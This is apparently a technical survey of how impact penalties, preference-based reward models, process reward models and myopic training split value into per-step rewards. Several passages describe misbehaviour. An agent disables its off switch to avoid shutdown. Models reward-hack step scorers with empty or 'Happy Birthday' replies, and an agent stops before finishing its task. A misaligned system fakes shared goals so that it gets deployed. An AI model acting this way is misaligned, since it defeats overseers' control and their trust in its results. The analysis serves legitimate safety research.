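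Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline also adds up changes along the path, but it counts only losses. It avoids the problem if R doesn't depend on the number of steps N, so that R is 1 for any state the agent can ever reach. In a deterministic world that doesn't change when the agent does nothing, a move can then only remove options, since anything reachable after the move was reachable before it. Successive losses add up to the total loss, and a round trip incurs no penalty.

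AUP's scale makes the total penalty depend on how the designer divides time. With a single auxiliary goal and γ close to 1, the scale is roughly V. Doubling V from 5 to 10 in one step gives a penalty of 5/5 = 1. Doubling it in five equal steps gives 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9, or about 0.75. AUP therefore penalizes an agent less for gaining power gradually. Without the scale, the two penalties would be equal.

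Shaping the auxiliary rewards with potentials doesn't change the best policy for each auxiliary goal. It doesn't change the unscaled penalty either, because a potential Φ lowers both Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) by Φ(s), which leaves their difference the same. But it does change the scaled penalty. If the two Q-values are 7 and 10, the scaled penalty is 3/10, or 0.3. A potential of 5 lowers them to 2 and 5, which raises the penalty to 3/5, or 0.6. This fault is easy to avoid, since Turner and colleagues also allow the penalty of some mild action to serve as the scale, which shaping doesn't affect, and their 2020 version omits the scale.

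### Damage that comes later

An agent that discounts its rewards also discounts its penalties. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 counts as 10 if the damage happens now, 3.7 if it happens after 100 steps and 1.3 after 200. Delaying both the task and the damage shrinks the reward by the same factor. But an agent that can collect the reward first and do the damage later has a reason to do so, even if the owner of a vase doesn't care whether it breaks in the morning or the afternoon.

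A different problem arises when comparing an action with doing nothing for a single step does not reveal all of the action's effects. In Turner and colleagues' example, the agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. They put the value of disabling the switch immediately at 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Doing nothing has a value of γ/(1 − γ), or 99, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. An agent that acts one step before it has to therefore gets a penalty of only 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would make it 100. (If the auxiliary goal also collects its reward for the step spent waiting, the penalty is zero.)

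Inaction rollouts correct this. The agent predicts what would happen if it disabled the switch and then did nothing for several steps, and compares that with doing nothing throughout. The agent is still on in the first prediction and off in the second, so the penalty is 100. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later moments, giving the moment k steps later a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. A vase that breaks k steps after a push counts for γᵏ of its full loss, or 37% for a delay of 100 steps.

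Rollouts don't give an agent a reason to prevent damage it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose losing the vase counts as 10 and the effort of closing the door counts as 1. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized 10 when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage. After that, the default outcome is a broken vase. Walking on adds no penalty, while closing the door adds 1 for the effort and, under AUP's absolute differences, another 10 for preventing the breakage. As in the round trip, the agent is penalized both for a change and for reversing it, but here the owner wants the reversal.

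Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), makes the same point about driving in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Once a car is moving, it runs a red light and hits a pedestrian by default, so braking looks like the intervention.

Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was the point of the task. The agent should close the door but not put the vase back on the belt, and a baseline treats both cases the same way. Vika suggests using the inaction baseline from the start of the run, which encourages both actions, and relying on the task reward to discourage putting the vase back. The task would reward the agent in every state where the vase is safe, instead of once for picking it up.

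Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects in those states. Some tasks also have no clear point of completion, and an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. The shutdown objection is decisive against a plain sum, but not against a single reward given at the end of the run if the vase is safe by then.

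### Experiments and later use

The early tests used gridworlds with a few dozen states. AUP with rollouts passed all five of Turner and colleagues' 2019 tests, which covered boxes in corners, a person in the way, an off switch, a rescued vase and a pallet moving towards a person. Without rollouts, it failed the off-switch test. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the box test.

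The 2020 experiments moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, which Wainwright and Eckersley presented in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). Cells grow and die by simple rules, and the agent earns rewards for creating or removing some of them while fragile green patterns are nearby. AUP used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

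| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | Similar | About 75% |
| Build among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

With a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in the second and third tasks, but it usually earned no reward in the last task. A large enough λ made the AUP agent stop moving.

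The side-effect score in these experiments compared the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had never acted, rather than summing effects over steps. An agent that disturbed a pattern and then restored it perfectly would have been penalized for both changes in training but received a perfect score in the test.

Recent work has kept the step-by-step form. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only harmful changes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace AUP's Q-values with scores from language models and hold the long-run average rate of violations to a target. They say that controlling an average is less suited to rare catastrophes. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures, without adding a penalty,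 how much fuel language-model agents will use to avoid killing animals that aren't mentioned in their instructions.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that the older measures are still limited to simple environments because they require the agent to observe the full state. Turner points out another limit in a comment on Vika's post. AUP measures the agent's own abilities, so the penalty isn't affected by vases on the other side of the planet that the agent would never use.

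### Harms the state leaves out

Suppose a robot breaks a family heirloom and puts an identical replica on the shelf. If the state records only what is on the shelf, the final state is the same as the initial one. AUP penalizes both the fall in V and the recovery, but it would give the same penalty if the robot had sent the heirloom away for cleaning and returned it. If the robot made the swap in a single step, AUP would give no penalty.

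Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar swap, in which an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. A penalty on the agent's overall control might not change, because one set of options replaces another. Relative reachability detects the loss because it compares the reachability of each state separately. This works only if the state distinguishes sushi from a vase. For the heirloom, the designer has to add a bit that records whether the object is the original.

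Recording the whole history in each state would make the method fail. Any action would then make every history that begins with doing nothing unreachable, so if each action leaves equally many possible histories, opening a door incurs the same penalty as burning down the house. History augmentation works here only if the designer can list which facts about the past matter, and impact penalties were supposed to make that sort of list unnecessary.

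Small steps can add up to a harm that no single step reveals. Suppose a factory robot gains 1 for each unit of solvent it dumps in a river, and the fish die after the thirtieth unit. The state records whether the fish are alive but not how much solvent is in the water. Only the thirtieth unit incurs a penalty, but the robot can't tell which unit it is dumping, so it learns the average penalty per unit. If the penalty for killing the fish is 45, the average is 1.5 and the robot never dumps any solvent. If the penalty is 15, the average is 0.5 and the robot kills the fish. If the state included a running total, the robot would stop at 29 units in both cases. If the fish die only after the run and the rollouts have ended, the robot gets no penalty for killing them.

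People's reference points can shift too, as they do in models of habit formation. Suppose an agent cuts a service from 8 units to zero. The stepwise baseline gives a penalty of 8 once, as if people got used to the cut immediately, while the inaction baseline gives a penalty of 8 at every step, as if they never did. If people's expectations move halfway to the new level each step, they feel losses of 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, which add up to 16. Neither baseline gives that total, but one that tracks people's current expectations would.

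The designer also has to decide whether getting used to a loss makes it less bad. If people notice only gaps of 2 or more between what they expect and what they get, an agent could remove the service one unit at a time without anyone noticing, because the gap would never quite reach 2.

### Charging once for the whole history

The future-tasks approach, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, comes close to a single charge. It rests on the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent receives an extra reward for the tasks it could still do:

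extra reward at step t = β × D × average over tasks i of Vᵢ(sₜ)

Each future task is to reach some state, β is the weight on future tasks, and D is 1 in the final state and 1 − γ in earlier states. As before, 1 − γ is the chance that the run ends at each step, so each state counts in proportion to the chance that the run ends there.

After discounting, these weights always add up to 1. In a run that ends after T steps, the final state has a weight of γᵀ and the earlier states share the remaining 1 − γᵀ. The agent therefore doesn't get more of this reward just because a run is longer. An agent that makes a round trip loses reward only for what it couldn't have done if the run had ended while it was away.

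On its own, the extra reward would lead the agent to snatch food from a diner, since some future task may need the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give credit for a task only up to what the agent could have achieved had it done nothing since the start. In a world without chance, the credit is the smaller of Vᵢ(sₜ) and Vᵢ(bₜ), and doing nothing always earns the most credit. Chance makes this harder. If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should let that accident happen but avoid breaking the vase in the other 90% of cases. It therefore has to know which case it is in, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how it could know this outside a simulator.

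In their gridworlds, an exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects wherever they could run it. It ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, where a neural-network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

Ways of measuring a whole history can still give different results. The table tracks one auxiliary goal, with γ = 0.9 and a baseline value of 10 throughout. Path length leaves out AUP's factor of γ and is not discounted.

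| History of V | Path length | Final loss | Largest loss | Future-tasks loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow and return: 10, 4, 4, 10, 10 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Break once: 10, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Wear down: 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.1 |

Of these histories, borrowing something and returning it scores worst by path length and best by final loss. Final loss is the right measure if nobody needed the thing in the meantime. But a plan to wreck a house and rebuild it would also score well by final loss, even though someone might shut the agent down halfway and leave the house wrecked. The future-task penalty accounts for such a shutdown because it treats any step as possibly the last.

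A designer could also cap the total impact of a history instead of penalizing each unit. The agent pursues its task normally, but any history over the limit gets a fixed, very low utility. Unlike a cap on expected harm, this is an ordinary expected utility over histories, so it doesn't violate the independence axiom. But it isn't a sum of Markov rewards on the original states. For example, with a path-length cap of 5, an agent that has already used 4 must refuse a change of 2 that it could have accepted at the start. Adding one number to the state, the running total, solves this. However, the cap gives the agent no reason to stay well below the limit, and in a chaotic world almost any action carries some risk of exceeding it.

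*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also judges whole histories. It compares the value people get from deploying an agent with two baselines. The first is the value they would have had without the agent. The second, typically much lower, is the value of a simple sequence of states unrelated to what people want. If the baselines are 100 and 20, an agent that achieves 60 has lost half of the difference between them. This separates a broken vase from a catastrophe better than any penalty per step. But the value of a history is still a discounted sum of rewards on states, so replacing the heirloom with a replica doesn't count as a loss unless the state records the switch.

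Every penalty so far also turns different harms into one number. AUP adds up changes across all its auxiliary goals, and λ weighs the total against success at the task. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) avoids this weighing by limiting harm first and letting the agent pursue its objective only within that limit. A designer who can't compare damage to a forest with damage to a family's belongings could go further and set a separate limit for each. But together the limits may rule out every useful plan and leave the agent with doing nothing, which may also break a limit if the agent is driving a car.

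## Do reward models treat human judgement as a sum over steps?

Reward models for robots and games usually treat human judgement as a sum over steps, while those for chatbots usually give one score to a whole answer. Unlike an impact penalty, which modifies a task reward the designer has already written, a reward model is for tasks where nobody can write one. People compare examples of behaviour, and a neural network learns to predict their choices. If people don't judge by adding up steps, a model that can only add may fit their choices by rewarding something nobody wants.

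### Adding up a clip

The standard method became popular after Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model r̂ gives a number to each combination of observation and action, and it predicts people's choices with the formula

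P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ₁r̂) / (exp(Σ₁r̂) + exp(Σ₂r̂))

where Σ₁r̂ and Σ₂r̂ are the total rewards of the two clips. Only the difference between the totals matters. Totals of 3 and 1 give clip 1 an 88% chance, and equal totals give it 50%. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Training adjusts r̂ until the predictions fit the choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for behaviour with a high total of r̂.

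The method uses the sum twice, first to explain a person's choice between two short clips and then to set the agent's goal over a whole run. The order of events has little room to matter in a two-second clip. But the agent's goal adds up the same per-step rewards over thousands of steps, a total that no person has judged.

Christiano and colleagues note that a sum without discounting treats people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that a reward could instead depend on the whole sequence of observations. Raters could also say that they were unable to compare two clips. The researchers left such pairs out of the training data, but the finished reward model still ranks them.

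Recent work still models human preferences using summed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls this model standard. It proposes comparing whole trajectories instead of short clips, partly because a wrong model of human choice does less damage that way. In its experiments, a computer generates the preferences from the same summing formula, so the results can't show whether people judge this way. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds people's reasons to the data but still scores each clip by its discounted total reward.

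Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for a simulated off-road robot, using 350 human comparisons and a discount factor of 0.9. That discount factor makes a near-collision 20 steps into a clip count only 12% as much as one at the start, and someone who cares about safety is unlikely to judge clips that way. Adding the learned reward to the task reward still raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%.

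Nayak and colleagues also point out that comparisons between clips don't determine the reward at each step. They therefore penalise rewards that are large or change sharply from one step to the next. This picks one way of dividing a clip's total reward among its steps, to keep training stable.

### One score for a whole answer

A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but this kind of training works on the whole response, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward model gives the complete answer one score. It doesn't add up scores for parts of the answer, so it can give a low score to an essay whose ending contradicts its opening, or a high score to a joke that works only because of its set-up. In the terms used for clips, each answer is a single step.

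*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) discusses chatbot training as a bandit problem, in which the system makes one choice, receives one score and starts afresh. Each conversation then counts separately, so additivity reappears at the level of whole conversations.

Suppose a user asks for a dinner idea every evening, and raters who see one conversation at a time give lentil soup a 9 and an omelette an 8. An assistant that maximises these scores recommends lentil soup every night. Each score is right for a single evening, but a user who likes variety would give the whole week a poor score. A reward model could learn this preference for variety only if raters saw several evenings together and the model had a record of earlier dinners.

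### A model that learns to prolong pain

Suppose people judge clips by the peak-end rule, averaging the worst moment and the last. Clip A contains two moments of severe pain, and clip B adds a moment of mild pain.

| Clip | Moments | Sum | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5, −5 | −10 | −5 |
| B | −5, −5, −2 | −12 | −3.5 |

People prefer B. When a summing model compares the two totals, the severe moments cancel, leaving r̂(mild pain). The model can therefore predict a majority for B only if r̂(mild pain) is positive. If 80% of raters choose B, the best fit is ln 4, or about 1.4. An agent trained on this reward gains about 1.4 from every further moment of mild pain. If stopping earns nothing, it will keep the mild pain going for as long as it can.

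The raters' judgements don't support this, because under their own rule a second mild moment leaves the average at −3.5. A reward that tracks changes in their judgement would be −5 for the first moment, 0 for the second, 1.5 for the third and 0 for any mild moment after that. Computing it requires remembering the worst moment so far and the latest one. An agent with this reward has no reason to prolong the pain beyond one mild moment, but it still prefers adding that moment to stopping. If that preference is a mistake, as it probably was in the cold-water experiment, modelling the raters more accurately will also reproduce their mistake more closely.

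The example is simpler than most real cases. *PREFAB* (2026) uses the peak-end rule to decide which parts of a recording people should label, and notes that peaks and ends are hard to define when many events overlap.

Comparing clips of equal length would remove this error. If clip A continued for one painless moment, its average would be −2.5 and people would prefer it to B. But a summing model would still ignore the order of moments. The clips (−5, −2) and (−2, −5) have the same total under any r̂, so the model predicts an even split, while people who judge by the worst and last moments prefer the first.

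Using clips of equal length also creates a problem, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) encountered in their experiments for *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change which clips the model predicts raters will prefer, but it can turn an agent that hurries to finish a run into one that never finishes. The raters have compared only clips of the same length, rather like Thornley's neutral agents, but the reward model turns their answers into preferences between runs of every length, so whether the agent tries to keep running depends on a constant that the data can't determine.

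### Judging clips by what they lead to

A person watching a clip may care about where it ends as well as what happens in it. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so a model that sums rewards over steps predicts that people will be indifferent between them, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

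Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, the amount by which each action falls short of the best one available:

regret = Σ[V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V* and Q* are the value functions for an agent that acts optimally from then on. The clip that heads for the goal has a regret of 0, and the other has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and must now retrace them. Regret also ignores luck. A clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins scores well under a sum, but under regret the purchase is still a bad decision.

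To test this, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who watched a delivery van move around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost a small amount that depended on the road. The regret model predicted the choices slightly better than the sum, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing gives 0.69). Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, but with larger sets both models always led to near-optimal driving.

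These results don't show whether people's own preferences are additive over time. In the instructions, every reward was in dollars and the aim was to maximise the van's financial outcome, so participants were judging the van against an additive goal that someone else had set.

Regret is itself a sum over steps. It replaces the reward at each step with the advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which already takes the future into account. In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine the case where people judge by regret but the designer fits the usual sum-of-rewards model. The model then learns the advantage, which the designer mistakes for reward. This does surprisingly little harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, the highest possible, so an agent that maximises total advantage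 still chooses the best actions. The advantage is the original reward after potential-based shaping, with V* as the potential.

That helps explain why the summing model works as well as it does. But the argument holds only if the learned numbers are accurate. If errors make the best action in each of four states worth 0.1 instead of 0, and those actions form a loop, each lap earns 0.4. The agent may then circle forever, like the simulated bicycle that kept collecting the same bonus.

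Reading the score as an advantage also makes better sense of chatbots in long conversations. Raters judge a reply partly by where it will take the conversation, but training treats the score as an immediate reward and ignores later turns, as if the discount factor were 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because choosing the action with the highest advantage at each step is already optimal. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this idea and argues that people also weigh how a decision could have turned out. They may prefer a choice with a worse result if it would have gone well in most other circumstances.

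Interpreting preferences as regret means assuming that raters know the best course of action, but often they don't. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A system that is given the real layout, and built on the assumption that the person knows it too, will infer that the left edge is valuable in itself.

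Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, adds a separate term for what the person expects to happen after the clip:

score = Σr(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T)

Here s_T is the clip's last state and V is the person's own estimate, which may be wrong. The mistaken belief about the left edge affects V but not r. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, any r that fits the person's choices between clips in this way also gives the person's ranking of complete futures. But one of the axioms is that some sum of Markov rewards represents that ranking, so the theorem assumes the goal is additive and shows how to recover it from choices between clips.

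The extra term can also account for the painful clips. If raters assume that the pain at the end of a clip will continue for another moment, clip A scores −10 − 5 = −15 and clip B scores −12 − 2 = −14. The raters then prefer B even though mild pain has its true value of −2. This comparison alone doesn't determine whether to change r or V, so fitting the model correctly would require other comparisons.

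### Rewards with a memory

To capture a preference that really does depend on the past, the model needs a memory. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, keep the sum but let each reward depend on a hidden state h:

G = ΣR(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, learns both the reward R and the rule δ for updating the memory. This is history augmentation, except that the network has to learn which facts about the past matter. It is trained on a single number for each trajectory, with no data on how much each step contributed.

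Early and colleagues used five tasks in which the visible state leaves out important information. In one, treasure is worth nothing unless the agent has already collected a key. In another, the treasure's value grows with the time the agent has spent in a charging zone. In the most complex, a simulated spacecraft must land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. The agent receives the learned memory along with the visible state, because otherwise it couldn't tell, for example, whether it had the key. Agents trained this way matched, and sometimes beat, agents that had access to the true rewards and hidden states.

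The peak-end rule, which a memory of two numbers could represent, was one of the motives for this work. But the trajectory scores came from a program, since experiments with people are expensive. The designers also knew in advance that two numbers would be enough for every task. The experiments show that a network can find a simple hidden rule when there is one, but human judgement may not follow such a simple rule.

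Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did use real human preferences. Their model changes the sum in two ways. The reward at each step may depend on everything earlier in the clip, and each reward has a weight that depends on the entire clip, including what comes later:

score = Σwₜr̂ₜ

A brief collision can therefore dominate the score of an otherwise uneventful clip. The table shows the average performance of agents trained on each kind of learned reward and of agents trained on the true task reward.

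| Tasks | Markov reward | Reward with recurrent memory | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Running and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Memory alone doesn't explain the large gain in the mazes. The recurrent model also has a memory, but it did little better than the Markov reward in the mazes and worse on the robot arm. The weights or the network design must account for much of the difference.

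The agent also maximises a different sum from the one this model learns. Kim and colleagues use the weighted sum to predict people's choices, but they give the agent only the unweighted r̂ₜ at each step. Suppose a clip has rewards of 1 and −1 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The model scores it at −0.6, in line with raters who care mostly about the bad moment, but the agent's total is 0. The weights can't simply be applied to the agent's rewards, because they depend on steps the agent hasn't taken yet.

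### Scoring each step of an argument

Language models that solve mathematical problems write out their reasoning, and a process reward model scores each step. A verifiable reward checks only the final answer. Step scores provide more feedback and can show where an argument went wrong, but one must then decide how to combine them.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
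| Three sound steps | 0.9 each | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Ten steps, one wrong | nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Ten sound steps | 0.9 each | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

The sum ranks a wrong ten-step solution far above a sound three-step one. It also depends on how the solution is divided into steps. Splitting a step that scores 0.9 into two that each score 0.9 adds 0.9 to the total but doesn't change the minimum.

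If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the entire argument is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of that step's probability. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the product, which is −0.32 for the three sound steps and −3.25 for the ten steps with a clear error. So a sum of logarithms ranks these two solutions correctly. But every step now lowers the total. Thirty sound steps total −3.16, almost as low as the ten steps with an error, which gives the model an incentive to write short arguments.

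Taking the minimum of the step scores rates an argument by its weakest step. This suits a proof, where one error is enough to invalidate the result, but it suits other reasoning less well. If a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, its solution still gets the mistaken step's low score, even though the answer is right. A solution with one serious error can also get the same score as a solution with five.

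When a language model writes a step, its state is the problem plus everything it has written so far, so missing history is not the difficulty here. A designer could even express the minimum score as a sum, by making the first step's reward its score and each later step's reward the change in the lowest score so far. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 then give rewards of 0.9, 0, −0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.1.

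### Training on the weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding up step scores is the main reason why training on process rewards tends to fail. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onward. In one example, a model writes three steps planning how to solve a problem and then six solution steps, several of which are wrong. The planning steps receive credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all the solution steps receive negative credits. Training therefore makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to attempt a solution.

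Their method, PURE, gives each step up to the worst one the worst step's score as its credit, and gives later steps nothing. In practice, the program multiplies every score rᵢ by a weight and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼexp(−rⱼ/T)

When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the ten steps with one error total about 0.10 and the three sound steps total 0.9, so the sound steps correctly rank higher. Despite the paper's title, the algorithm still adds up rewards. But each reward now depends on the other scores in the solution, including later ones, so the algorithm can't calculate it until the solution is complete. In the planning example, all nine steps now receive negative credit, with the largest penalty at the first mistake.

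Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. They then used about 8,000 mathematical problems to train three language models from the Qwen2.5 family. One version received only step scores, and another received only a check of the final answer. A mixed version received step scores on every problem and an answer check on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems, using the best checkpoint from each run.

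| Language model | Before training | Answer check only | Step scores, minimum | Mixed, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

When step scores were summed, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 training steps, and mixing in checked answers didn't prevent this. By training step 80, the model's average accuracy was around 30, well below where it had started. When the minimum step score was used instead, training was stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as training with the answer check in about 30% of the training steps.

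The difference between the sum and the minimum is large enough to be convincing. The evidence that the mixed version beats the answer check is weaker. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixed version leads by 5 points, but 4.5 of those come from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%.

Using the minimum step score delays reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing the task, but doesn't prevent it. In the run with step scores alone, the scores rose sharply at around training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can score a harmless opening highly even when no solution follows. An answer with no mistakes has a high minimum even if it has no content. Checking some of the final answers fixed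 this, because the empty replies failed the check.

Another failure came from the way the algorithm divided solutions into steps. One version measured whether a solution was better than usual by comparing each step's reward with the average step reward in other solutions to the same problem. This penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to write each solution as a single step. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by making the comparison token by token.

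### Later tests

Two surveys agree that summing step scores is a problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes summation as a structural bias that lets a few high-scoring steps compensate for wrong ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains how a model can inflate its total score by adding safe steps that contribute nothing to the answer.

Later experiments suggest that the quality of the scores matters at least as much as how they are combined. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE's minimum with two step scorers, one trained with labelled steps and one without. With the supervised scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, about as quickly as it had under summation in the earlier work, while the smaller 1.5B model lasted several hundred iterations. With the unsupervised scorer, the smaller model was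 4 points more accurate, on average, than one trained on checked answers. Both scorers eventually failed on Qwen2.5-7B.

Other researchers connect the step scores to the final result. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a step scorer using only whether the final answer was right, while also learning which step to blame when it was wrong. The steps don't need labels, but the scorer is still less accurate than those trained on human labels. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) makes each step's reward depend on how the step relates to the final outcome. Training stayed stable with these rewards, whereas with ordinary process rewards the language model's scores rose quickly while its accuracy fell and its text became repetitive.

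Agents outside mathematics have also learned to prepare without finishing. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, using step rewards for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage, and a separate reward for the finished result. After the 30th training update, the step rewards kept rising while the reward for results fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing anything. Reducing the weight on the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for one trained on results alone, so the step rewards had improved the results very little.

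## Does short-sightedness make sense without per-step rewards?

Short-sightedness makes sense only once someone has divided utility into steps, and a preference over whole histories doesn't determine how to divide it. A designer can move reward from a later step to an earlier one without changing any history's total, and still change the behaviour of an agent that looks only at its next reward. AI safety researchers are interested in such agents because agents that ignore the future should have no reason to scheme for future gains. A training method called MONA deliberately uses the division into steps by having an overseer decide how much credit each step deserves for its later effects.

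### Kinds of myopia

A time-limited myopic agent has a discount factor of 0, so it counts only the reward for the current step. An episode-limited one adds up only its rewards from the current episode, such as a game or a conversation.

The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the appeal of time-limited myopia with an agent that imitates a person. A far-sighted imitator might give the person a very simple plan today, because someone following a simple plan is easier to imitate tomorrow. A myopic imitator would gain nothing from doing so.

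The larger hope is that short-sightedness would prevent deception. Suppose a system has goals its developers would reject, and it pretends to share theirs so that they deploy it unchanged. By pretending, it loses 2 units of reward now and gains 100 after 50 steps. With γ = 0.99, the gain is worth about 60 now, so the system does better by pretending. With γ = 0, the gain is worth nothing, so the system would never give up reward now for reward later and would have no motive to deceive anyone in this way.

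That hope depends on myopic cognition, in which the trained system itself cares only about the short term. Developers directly control only myopic training, in which they reward the system for short-term results. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, describes a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It might learn to want coins only within those ten minutes or over all time. If both goals earn the same reward, the reward does not favor the shorter one. Evolution never selected people for their effects on the world a trillion years from now, yet some people care about those effects.

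### Moving a reward changes the choice

Suppose action A earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while action B earns nothing now and 3 at the next step. A time-limited myopic agent takes A. The designer then uses potential-based shaping, assigning a potential of 2 to the state that follows B and 0 to every other state.

| Rewards | Action A | Action B | Myopic agent's choice | Choice by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
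| Original | 1 | 0, then 3 | A | B |
| Shaped | 1 | 2, then 1 | B | B |

The shaping theorem still holds, but it guarantees unchanged choices only for an agent whose discount factor matches the γ in the bonus, γΦ(s') − Φ(s). With γ = 0, the bonus would be −Φ(s), which is the same for both actions and so wouldn't affect the myopic agent's choice. Here the designer cares about the undiscounted total, so the bonus uses γ = 1. The two rows therefore represent the same preference for the designer but different preferences for the myopic agent.

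Utilities that aren't sums have the same problem. The history-based rewards for such a utility depend on the values of unfinished histories, which the designer can choose freely. If those values are all zero, a myopic agent has no reason to prefer one action over another until the last step. If the value of each unfinished history is the highest expected utility still achievable from it, the same agent acts as if it planned ahead perfectly.

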